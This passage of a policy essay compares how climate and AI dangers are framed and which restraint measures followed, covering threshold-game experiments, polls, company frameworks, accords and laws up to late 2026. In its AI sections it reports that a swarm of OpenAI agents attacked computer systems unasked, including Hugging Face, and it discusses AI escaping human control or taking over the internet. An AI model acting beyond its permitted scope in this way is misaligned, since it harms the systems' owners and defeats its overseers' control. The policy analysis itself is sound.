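*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a similar 2025 comparison of messages, found that one popular message, telling people about their carbon footprints, did not change their behaviour, while other approaches did better. BP had promoted this kind of message. Specialists are not good at predicting such failures. When academics tried to forecast Vlasceanu's American results, they predicted the effects on belief and policy support better than the public did, but neither group accurately predicted the effect on tree planting.

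### Why warnings may have so little effect

Bernauer and McGrath suggest that people enter these experiments "pre-treated", having spent years hearing arguments about the climate and choosing news that suits their politics, so one more paragraph changes little. If so, framing should have more effect when the danger is unfamiliar and people have not yet taken sides.

A frightening message may also give people a reason not to believe it. Denter (2025), in *Motivated Reasoning and the Political Economy of Climate Change Inaction*, built a mathematical model of voters who feel anxious about the future and can partly choose how seriously to take a warning. In the model, severe climate change makes voters worse off whatever the government does, and worse still if it does nothing. If climate change turns out to be mild, a strong climate policy is wasted, and Denter sets the resulting loss at 1.

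A voter who expects the government to act compares two unpleasant thoughts:

- If the warning is false, the policy is a waste, which costs 1.
- If the warning is true, the policy is worthwhile, but the unavoidable damage remains.

If the unavoidable damage is 0.5, the voter finds it less painful to believe the warning. If it is 2, disbelief is more comfortable, so the voter rejects the warning. Politicians who want to win then propose policies for mild climate change, even when they know it is severe. A voter who expects the government to do nothing prefers disbelief in both cases, since believing the warning would mean expecting to suffer the full damage.

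In this model, a catastrophic warning fails because it leaves people nothing to hope for, and even a moderate warning fails if they distrust the government. That would fit the French carbon tax, which few people expected to reduce emissions. But Denter deduces this result from assumptions about voters and takes only a first look at real data. The frightening account in the 63-country experiment reduced policy support mostly among people who already doubted climate change, which is consistent with the model but does not test it.

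### Paying to avoid a shared loss

In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues published a game that makes the choice about payment real. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated part of the experiment in 2018, describes the rules:

1. Six players each receive €40.
2. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund.
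3. If the fund reaches €120, the players keep whatever they have left, and the researchers spend the fund on a newspaper advertisement about climate change.
4. If the fund falls short, everyone risks losing whatever they have left.

An equal share of the target is €20, so players who all pay their share each keep €20. Milinski varied the chance of losing everything after a failure, with ten groups at each level:

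| Chance of loss | Expected money left if nobody pays | Average collected | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €36 | €73 | 0 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €92 | 1 of 10 |
| 90% | €4 | €118 | 5 of 10 |

The size of the danger clearly mattered. At a 10 per cent chance of loss, paying made no financial sense, since a player could expect to keep €36 by doing nothing. At 90 per cent, paying was worth €16 more to each player than doing nothing, yet half of the groups still failed. Most of the failed groups came close, so the problem was probably poor coordination more than a lack of concern. Players could see what others had paid but could not discuss who would cover the rest.

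### A known limit and an unknown one

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) let players communicate and varied what the players knew. They divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips, which represented emission cuts, and a separate €20 to cover any losses. The instructions did not mention climate change.

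The first ten chips cost a player €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip that anyone bought paid each of the ten players €0.05, which represented the benefit of slower warming. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold number, every player lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, though neither was binding.

When everyone knows that the threshold is 150 chips, an equal share is 15 chips. These cost a player €6 (ten cheap ones and five expensive ones). Compare that player's result with the result of buying nothing while the other nine pay their share:

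- Buying 15 chips: 11 − 6 + (150 × 0.05) = €12.50
- Buying none: 11 + (135 × 0.05) − 15 = €2.75

Each player's contribution is decisive, so free-riding costs €9.75. But if the other nine buy nothing, one person's 20 chips cannot reach 150, so that person may as well buy nothing too. The players therefore need to trust one another, but nobody gains by cheating once they do.

An unknown threshold removes that discipline. Suppose it is equally likely to lie anywhere between *a* and *b* chips. Within that range, one more chip raises the chance of safety by 1/(*b* − *a*). If each of *N* players would lose *X*, the chip is worth:

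- to the player who buys it: *X*/(*b* − *a*)
- to the whole group: *N* × *X*/(*b* − *a*)

Barrett and Dannenberg used a range of 100 to 200 chips, so one more chip reduced the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction was worth €15/100 = €0.15 to the buyer and €1.50 to the group. Each chip also paid every player €0.05, which raised these values to €0.20 and €2. An expensive chip cost €1, so the group gained €1 overall and the buyer lost €0.80.

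The cheap chips cannot solve the problem, because buying all 100 only brings the group to the bottom of the range. Below that point, a cheap chip costs €0.10 and returns €0.05 to its buyer. Purely selfish players would therefore buy nothing and each end up €4 down, although they would each have €10 if they all bought all their chips.

The students were not purely selfish, but the results were close to what this reasoning predicts. Barrett and Dannenberg also tested uncertainty about the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20. The figures below are group averages in chips:

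| What players knew | Proposed | Pledged | Bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold only | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Loss only | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Groups that did not know the threshold proposed and pledged more than groups that did, but bought about half as much, and most of their players broke their pledges. In groups that knew the threshold, 98 per cent of players bought at least what they had pledged, and the only two groups that failed did so because one player in each bought far less. The students who played said afterwards that they had used proposals and pledges to encourage others to contribute.

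Even without a known threshold, at least 36 per cent of players bought only the ten cheap chips. Real climate policy has also progressed fastest where clean technology is cheap, but free-riding could produce that pattern without any threshold.

### How precise the limit has to be

For an expensive chip to be worth buying, its value to the buyer has to be at least €1. With the €0.05 included, the condition is:

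*X* ≥ 0.95 × (*b* − *a*)

If the threshold is unknown within a range of 100 chips, a selfish player would have to face a loss of at least €95 for contributing to be worthwhile. If the threshold is known, a loss of €5.25, about one-eighteenth as much, is enough to make an equal share worth paying, provided the others pay theirs. Doubling the loss from €15 to €30 would raise the value of a chip only from €0.20 to €0.35, while keeping the loss at €15 and narrowing the range from 100 chips to 15 would raise it to €1.05.

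With a loss of €15, the condition holds only if the range is no wider than 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, compared results on both sides of that line, again with ten groups of ten for each range:

| Threshold | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
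| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 game each had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping the loss, but every group in the 140–160 game suffered it, so a small increase in uncertainty was enough to end cooperation.

Better science might narrow the range in time, for example by detecting signs that an ice sheet is close to collapse. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether this would help with 240 people at an Australian university, in groups of six. Each player had $40 to contribute over ten rounds. In most groups, the threshold could lie anywhere from $0 to $240, and some of these groups received an unexpected warning in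 round six. A warning that narrowed the range to $108–132 increased cooperation and made disaster less likely, but not reliably. A warning that narrowed it only to $84–156 did not help.

Climate scientists are far from such precision. Barrett and Dannenberg cite an estimate that the great ice sheets could become unstable at a carbon dioxide concentration between 350 and 550 parts per million. The concentration is already above 420, so a precise warning might come too late for emission cuts to prevent the collapse.

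If the games are a guide, knowing exactly where the limit lies may increase cooperation more than hearing a more alarming account of what happens beyond it. Weitzman's argument about catastrophic tails may justify heavy spending by the world as a whole, but it gives any one country little reason to pay. Emergency language usually makes the danger sound larger, and honest risk language includes a wide range for the limit, but neither provides a precise limit that would make each country's contribution decisive.

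If campaigners announced an exact limit without knowing where disaster begins, people who saw it pass without disaster would have reason to doubt the next warning. Negotiators have come close to this with 1.5°C and 2°C, which are political goals informed by science, not points where scientists know that disaster begins. A warning that admits the threshold is uncertain still has some value. Hurlstone and colleagues cite an experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg (2013) in which people contributed more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when they faced no threshold at all.

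### From students to governments

The stakes in these games were small, since a loss of €15 does not threaten a livelihood or an election. Larger stakes might make people more careful or more selfish, and the games cannot show which. Most players were students or others from a university, who may be more used to calculating expected losses than the general public.

The players in Magdeburg also had identical costs and benefits, whereas a large country suffers more of the damage from its own emissions than a small one, and so has more reason to cut them. In the 2018 repeat of Milinski's game, researchers gave players unequal amounts of money, and poorer players gave up a larger share than richer ones. In another experiment, described by Hurlstone and colleagues, rich players who had paid nothing in the early rounds tended to keep paying little. Pledges helped those groups avoid disaster, because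 the rich could promise to make up the difference. But *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that communication strengthened cooperative players and had no effect on committed free-riders.

A player in a laboratory game decides alone, pays with their own money and benefits personally. In climate policy, the people who decide, pay and benefit are often different. The experiments also leave out lobbying by oil companies and opposition parties that promise to refund the money. The high success rates in games with a known threshold therefore probably overstate a treaty's chances.

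The effects of messages may also fade, which matters because a carbon tax has to survive years of opposition from sceptical commentators. The 63-country experiment measured attitudes within minutes of each exercise. Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood showed Americans news articles about climate change and then surveyed the same people several times. They reported in 2022 that accurate science coverage improved people's beliefs at first, but the improvement soon faded, and articles by sceptical commentators could reverse it.

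Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that governments should not rely on fear of a threshold that nobody can locate. A treaty can set its own penalty for staying out, as the Montreal Protocol did with its trade restrictions. Countries then know what they would lose by not joining, even if scientists remain uncertain about the ice sheets.

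## How AI danger has been framed and what restraint has followed

People who warn about AI mostly fear that someone will use it for a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or that its developers will lose control of a system that acts on its own. Like climate change, these dangers can be described as risks to manage or as threats to survival. Researchers have begun to study which description officials, scientists and companies choose, and the events of 2026 show what some of these people and companies did next.

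### Threat and risk in American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 25 American texts and statements from government bodies, technical and scientific groups, and two news organisations, CNN and the *New York Times*. The researchers marked passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", and recorded how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

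They found two ways of talking about danger. Some texts named an enemy and called for urgent action, while others described possible harms and proposed rules and monitoring. The code "regulation" overlapped with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" only 7 times. Two official documents show the contrast:

| Share of all codes in the document | National Security Commission on AI, 2019 | President Biden's executive order, 2023 |
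|---|---|---|
| "Militarization" | 10.7% | 1.6% |
| "Regulation" | 3.3% | 20.3% |

The commission, which advised the president and Congress, mentioned China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that an institution's job influences its language, since security bodies look for adversaries and other departments look for things to regulate. They left open whether party also matters, because most of the threat-based texts dated from Donald Trump's first term but one of his 2020 orders leaned towards risk.

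They conclude that managing AI as a risk would lead to more lasting and cooperative policy. They cannot show this with their method, which measures what people wrote and not what followed. Biden's order is a discouraging example. It required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. However, a president can revoke any executive order, whatever language it uses.

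### One vocabulary for different problems

American, European and Chinese officials all say they want AI to be safe. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, examined whether they mean the same thing, using official policy texts from 2023 to 2025. They moved a window of 15 words through the texts and recorded which terms appeared in it together. They then scored the link between each pair of terms, *x* and *y*:

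score = ln[*p*(*x*, *y*) ÷ (*p*(*x*) × *p*(*y*))] ÷ −ln *p*(*x*, *y*)

Here *p* is the share of windows that contain a term, or both terms. The score is 0 if two terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they always appear together. Suppose each term appears in 10 per cent of windows and both appear in 5 per cent. By chance, both would appear in 1 per cent, so the score is ln 5 ÷ −ln 0.05, or about 0.54.

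| | Best-connected term | Term most closely linked to "safety" | What officials regulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | "High risk" | "Health" (0.52) | A product that needs a certificate |
| United States | "Risk" | "Robustness" (0.38) | A system that should work reliably in each industry |
| China | *Anquan*, which means both safety and security | "Stability" (0.24) | Services and content that could disturb public order |

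Guo and Zhang argue that governments use the same words while regulating different things, which they call "structural incommensurability". If they are right, every major power could sign a declaration on AI safety without accepting any shared duty.

The evidence is uneven. "Health" appeared in 975 windows in the European texts, but "robustness" appeared in only 15 in the American ones, the number a single mention would produce if the window moved one word at a time. The American texts also included the executive order that Trump revoked. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts describe an ideal and that officials may enforce something different. Even so, the European and Chinese results cast doubt on whether a shared vocabulary of risk means agreement on limits.

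### National security against the security of humanity

Sears argued that great powers tend to neglect dangers to humanity when they see one another as the greater threat. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells apply this to AI. The argument runs as follows:

1. If the danger is AI itself, an uncontrolled American system threatens China and an uncontrolled Chinese system threatens the United States. Both countries would gain from joint limits.
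2. If the danger is that a rival will build powerful AI first, the same forecast of its power becomes a reason to go faster.
3. When one country speeds up, the other has more reason to fear it and speeds up too. Neither then trusts the other to keep to a limit.

AI danger has been framed both as a risk to manage and as a threat from a rival country. In 2023 AI scientists and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who had founded an AI investment firm, published an essay that presented China as the main threat and the "free world" as what needed protecting. Also in 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as humans.

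National security concerns do not always lead to a race, however. A government that fears terrorists may require AI companies to stop their models from helping anyone make a biological weapon, which also protects other countries. American companies that guard their models against Chinese spies also protect them from criminals. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that the United States gave up its biological weapons for national security reasons before countries negotiated a ban. But the Soviet Union signed the ban and then secretly expanded its own programme, which makes the precedent less reassuring.

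Restraint therefore seems to depend more on what officials name as the source of the danger than on whom they want to protect. A government has its own reasons for restraint if it fears that AI will fall into the wrong hands or escape control, but not if it fears a rival's lead.

In 2022, rivalry with China led the United States to begin limiting sales of advanced chips there. The limits are legally binding and have cost the chip maker Nvidia billions of dollars in sales. They outlasted a change of president, although Trump later loosened them. But the United States imposed them to slow down China, and American AI companies can still buy as many chips as they can afford.

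It is hard to tell how much of this comes from framing. Officials may talk about China because it is a strong competitor, in which case different language would not remove the incentive to race.

### Expert reports and company thresholds

The closest equivalent to the IPCC for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a summit in Britain in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute. They published the first full edition in January 2025 and another in February 2026. Like the IPCC, they summarise the evidence and leave policy to governments, but they do not need governments to approve their summary line by line. This lets them publish faster, but it also gives governments less reason to feel bound by the findings.

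In their safety frameworks, the large AI companies have promised to test whether a model has reached certain thresholds, such as being able to help a beginner make a biological weapon. If it has, the company must add safeguards before releasing it. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 had reached such a threshold, so it added protections against misuse and theft and released the model.

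This is risk management much as the IPCC recommends it, with observation and revision built in. A threshold can require real restraint if the safeguards are not ready, but the companies write the thresholds themselves and can change them. In 2025 OpenAI added a provision allowing it to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. A company that used such a provision would hold back only as long as its competitors did.

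### Limited release and calls to slow down

In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI was "such a glittering prize" that civilisation would struggle to restrain it at all (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

Three months later Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because it judged the model to be so much better at hacking than earlier models. Only selected organisations were given access, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though Epoch AI was less sure about the model's ability to find them. Anthropic gave up sales by limiting access, and defenders gained some time. But on 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests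 to a weaker model. The restriction had lasted about two months and had not stopped Anthropic from developing more capable models.

By August, companies still had no formal agreement to slow down (Siegler, 2026, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*), although the White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before wide release. A month later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons to slow down. AI had begun to speed up AI development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

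The measures he proposed were milder than his warning. His plan was for companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, for democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, and for governments then to seek an agreement with China. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Methmann and Rothe found the same combination of alarming language and risk management in climate politics.

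Other companies responded within hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace on 12 September and put safety ahead of growth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised to admit outside evaluators. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) adds that OpenAI had put off selling shares to the public that year while it worked on safety, which may have been a real cost. But the same report lists competition, profit, China and Trump's opposition as obstacles to any joint slowdown.

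Antitrust law soon became another obstacle. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down was an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said they did not need to wait for one. Whatever its merits, the suit gives companies a reason to act separately, and restraint costs a company most when it acts alone.

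### Accords and declarations

On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It commits the companies to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no binding rules, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

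The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings of serious incidents. According to The Next Web, a technology news site, the call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

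On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. His call does not yet oblige any government to act.

### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic said it would use the time to improve security and alignment (making AI behave as people intend). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from developing more capable models to projects such as alignment. According to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026), it will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve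 later ones.

Of the voluntary measures taken in 2026, this six-week delay comes closest to costly restraint because it directly affects the development of more powerful AI. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He promised to extend the delay if safety had not improved enough by January.

There are reasons to doubt that the delay cost Anthropic much. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a serious loss. In September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had already questioned whether the public should trust a company to regulate itself while it was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Mowshowitz, who is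 generally more alarmed than Karpf, judged in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes does not.

The delay is also small compared with the recent acceleration. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the company would still advance over the year at:

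2 × (46 ÷ 52) = about 1.8 times the earlier pace

Rivals could also use the six weeks to catch up, much as a steelworks can move across a border to avoid a carbon tax. Even Amodei, who supports slowing down, rejects a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

According to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026), OpenAI echoed Anthropic's call for guardrails on the day of the announcement. A week later the two companies were sharing data on how fast their models were improving but disagreed on how to measure progress and when to slow down, according to Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026).

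### Binding law and the four conditions

The EU's AI Act is the most extensive binding law on AI. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. China requires companies to register and test AI services, but Guo and Zhang found that its rules focus on controlling content.

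The European and Californian laws do not limit how capable a model may become or how quickly a company may develop it. Amodei has proposed an American law that would set such limits by blocking the training or release of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He had already argued in June that Trump's executive order on AI should require testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

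The table applies the four conditions for costly restraint to what companies and governments have done so far:

| Measure | Visible near-term cost | Less danger than otherwise | Lasting | Acts on the danger itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited release of Claude Mythos Preview | Yes, lost sales | Probably, for a time | No, about two months | Partly, by limiting access |
| Laboratory leaders' support for slowing down | Little so far | No clear effect yet | Unknown | Only if they act on it |
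| White House accord | Small | Unclear | Voluntary | Partly, through audits |
| Paris Call | Small | Unclear | Voluntary | Partly, through testing |
| Anthropic's training delay | Yes, of disputed size | Only if rivals do not fill the gap | At least six weeks | Yes |
| EU and Californian laws | Some, for compliance | Plausible but unmeasured | More than a promise | Partly, without limiting capability |
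| American chip export limits | Yes, for chip makers | Disputed | Yes, though weaker | Only by slowing a rival |

None of these measures clearly meets all four conditions. The laws are the most likely to last, and Anthropic's delay addresses the danger most directly. Most of the voluntary measures are only months old, so their durability is largely untested.

### Public support for slowing AI

Polls have found that most Americans favour caution. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 69 per cent supported one. Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked a different question that year and found 51 per cent in favour of a pause and 25 per cent against, so the wording probably affects the results a good deal.

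In 2025, 80 per cent told Gallup that the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed AI development, while 9 per cent preferred faster development. A poll that autumn by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, found that 64 per cent wanted nobody to build superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe. All four polls predate the events of 2026, and opinion may have shifted since.

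Only the Gallup question mentioned a trade-off, and it was mild, because people who rarely use AI or dislike it may not see slower development as a loss. None of the four asked people to accept a higher price, a smaller pension or a longer wait for a new medicine. Such sacrifices can matter a lot to people. In climate surveys, 40 per cent of Americans opposed a climate charge of even $1 a month.

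## Which climate lessons carry over to AI

Restraint in AI has too short a record to teach much, so several writers have turned to climate and energy policy for advice. An article in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, draws four lessons:

- Even a small chance of catastrophe can justify strong policy, as Weitzman argued about climate change.
- People accept wind farms and oil fields more readily if these bring local jobs and tax revenue, so companies that build data centres should offer the same.
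- Governments could put some of the profits from AI into a permanent fund, as Alaska and Norway do with oil revenue.
- Governments should plan early for workers who may lose their jobs to AI, as they need to do for coal and oil workers.

Only the first lesson is about restraint, and applying the second and third could reduce it. The article cites a report that local opposition has halted or delayed about $156 billion of investment in American data centres. If companies won residents over, they would probably build more. A permanent fund would give every citizen a stake in the industry's growth, much as Alaska's yearly oil dividend gives residents a reason to oppose limits on drilling.

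Other writers disagree about how fast to move. In *After Paris*, Perlo (2025) compares the international AI summits with the climate conferences, which took 21 meetings to produce the Paris Agreement, and wants governments to start drafting binding rules before experts agree on the danger. But *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, an online essay from 2023, recommends patience. Solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as in 2023, and campaigners spent those decades building organisations that could use the technology once it became cheap. One of the essay's main examples of success is the Inflation Reduction Act, parts of which Congress has since repealed.

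### How the two problems compare

The table compares the features that made restraint easy or hard in the climate case:

| Feature | Climate change | AI | Restraint on AI is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Worst damage decades away | Worst damage possibly years away | Harder to organise, easier to justify |
| Number of actors | Nearly 200 governments and billions of emitters | A few leading companies, mostly in two countries | Easier for now |
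| Safe substitute | Cheap for electricity, expensive for much of industry | No proven way to control very powerful AI | Harder |
| Who bears the cost | Drivers, households and miners, almost at once | Companies and investors first, then people who would have benefited | Easier at first |
| Visible damage | Floods, fires and heatwaves | Few large incidents so far | Harder |
| Measurable limit | Tonnes and degrees | No agreed unit of danger | Harder |
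| Checking compliance | Fuel records and satellites | Countable chips, but hidden training | Harder |
| Opposing industry | Rich and long established | Rich and growing fast, but divided | Uncertain |

The speed of AI development is a problem because treaties take years to negotiate. But it also removes a common reason for doing little, which is that the damage is far off. At a discount rate of 4 per cent a year, $100 of damage a century away counts as about $2 today, while the same damage five years away counts as $82. People who paid for AI safety could also expect to benefit themselves.

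Writers disagree about how many actors are involved in AI. *Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by a climate campaigner, counts a handful of laboratories and one or two dozen states that matter. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says AI involves more diverse actors than climate change. The campaigner's count fits the most powerful models today, but it may not for long. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

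A more serious difficulty is that powerful AI has no safe substitute. An electric car does the same job as a petrol car and may cost less to run. Customers want AI that follows instructions, which gives companies some commercial reason to work on control. But Rendall and colleagues point out that building powerful AI is faster and easier without worrying about safety. The ozone treaty offers some hope, because industry developed many substitutes for CFCs only after governments had agreed to limits. A limit on AI might push companies to invest in safety research. However, chemists in 1987 had a list of promising molecules to test, and nobody has a comparable list of methods for controlling a superintelligence.

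The cost of restraint would at first fall on people who can afford it. A limit on AI would not raise anyone's petrol bill, and *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* calls the direct cost of safety measures trivial compared with the trillions needed to replace the world's energy system. That comparison leaves out the benefits people would have to wait for, which could be very large. The climate campaigner notes that nobody said fossil fuels would cure cancer. But patients rarely know which treatment a delay has kept from them, so they are less likely to protest than drivers who see the price of petrol. If a slowdown lowered share prices and pensions, the cost would become much more visible.

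Damage from AI is also harder to see coming. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares AI to the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times before exploding on its tenth launch in 1986. Those nine successes had encouraged engineers to neglect safety warnings. A run of harmless AI models could reassure people in the same way.

Anyone with the right instrument can measure carbon dioxide in the air, but AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it. Inspectors could count chips and find large data centres by their electricity use. They would need access to a company's computers to learn what it was training. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a 2026 paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues for the London institute Chatham House, argues that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights, the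 numbers that make up a trained model. It adds that the United States currently prefers to shield its AI industry from regulation.

### AI lobbying and fossil fuel lobbying

AI companies have started to spend on politics much as oil companies did. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) calculates that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 American midterm elections. Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) reports that some of these groups, backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent money to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who proposed them.

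By comparison, organisations on all sides spent about $120 million a year lobbying Congress on climate change between 2000 and 2016. The two figures measure different kinds of spending, but they show that the AI industry quickly became a large political donor. It could afford to give far more. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a forecast that the largest computing companies would invest $527 billion in 2026, or about $180 million every three hours.

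Like climate lobbying, AI lobbying seems to increase when new laws are likely. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports a sharp rise in this spending in the third quarter of 2026, as the industry faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation.

But the AI industry is more divided than the oil industry was in the 1990s. The $180 million includes money from Anthropic, whose chief executive wants a law that could block dangerous models, so the total does not measure opposition to limits. The industry also has fewer natural allies. Coal miners campaigned against the Kyoto Protocol to protect their jobs, whereas many workers fear that AI will take theirs. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that the industry's groups changed tactics after a backlash from both parties. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026)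 reported that these groups did poorly in the elections, while groups that favoured safety rules did well.

The arguments against limits differ too. Exxon disputed the science for years, while several AI companies say that their products could be extremely dangerous. The main argument against limits on AI is that China would not observe them, which redirects responsibility. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that "US-associated actors" invented and spread most of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. The rivalry is real, since China was expected to invest $98 billion in AI in 2025, but a country can invest heavily in AI without trying to be the first to build superintelligence.

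### The case for urgency

Iterative risk management depends on noticing a mistake in time to correct it. If an AI system escapes human control, there may be no chance to correct the mistake. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) therefore argues that states must act before they have conclusive evidence, which may come too late.

The history of nuclear weapons gives another reason to hurry. In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), Matthew Rendall argues that when the bomb was new, leaders disagreed about whether it threatened humanity. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had built their defences around the bomb and could not easily give it up. The low yearly risk also makes delay tempting. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, each president can expect to leave office without one, but the chance of at least one war in a century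 is 63 per cent. AI companies could face the same temptation, since each new model may seem only slightly more dangerous than the last.

These are good arguments for acting early, but governments can do that without declaring an emergency, as they did with CFCs.

A second argument for urgency is that people pay attention only briefly. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) concludes that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis", although it accepts that the Montreal Protocol was an exception. Wilkinson and colleagues agree that a crisis may be the best chance for binding AI rules, because it can weaken the opposition for a short time. Their examples had very different results:

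- **Chernobyl, 1986.** Governments adopted two nuclear conventions within five months. These required countries to report accidents and arranged for them to help one another, but did not make anyone close a reactor.
- **The financial crisis of 2007–08.** Regulators raised the core capital that banks must hold from 2 to 7 per cent of their risk-weighted assets. This was a real cost to the banks, and the rule has lasted.
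- **COVID-19.** Millions of people died, but governments agreed on few binding rules for the next pandemic.

Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules if its cause is clear, it hurts all the major powers equally, people trust the experts, and suitable institutions already exist. They based this list on only three detailed cases, so it is more a hypothesis than a finding. It fits the climate record, in which floods and heatwaves have hurt some countries much more than others.

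*Notes from the other existential risk* is more sceptical that crises lead to action. Neither Hurricane Sandy in 2012 nor Pakistan's floods in 2022 led to changes on the scale of the problem. The campaigner expected attention to fade just as quickly after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. So far that prediction looks half right, since some companies have taken small steps but no government has limited how capable a model may become.

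### The case for routine

People who prefer to talk about risk worry that alarm could speed up a race. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is racing to superintelligence, but warn that China may feel forced to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way.

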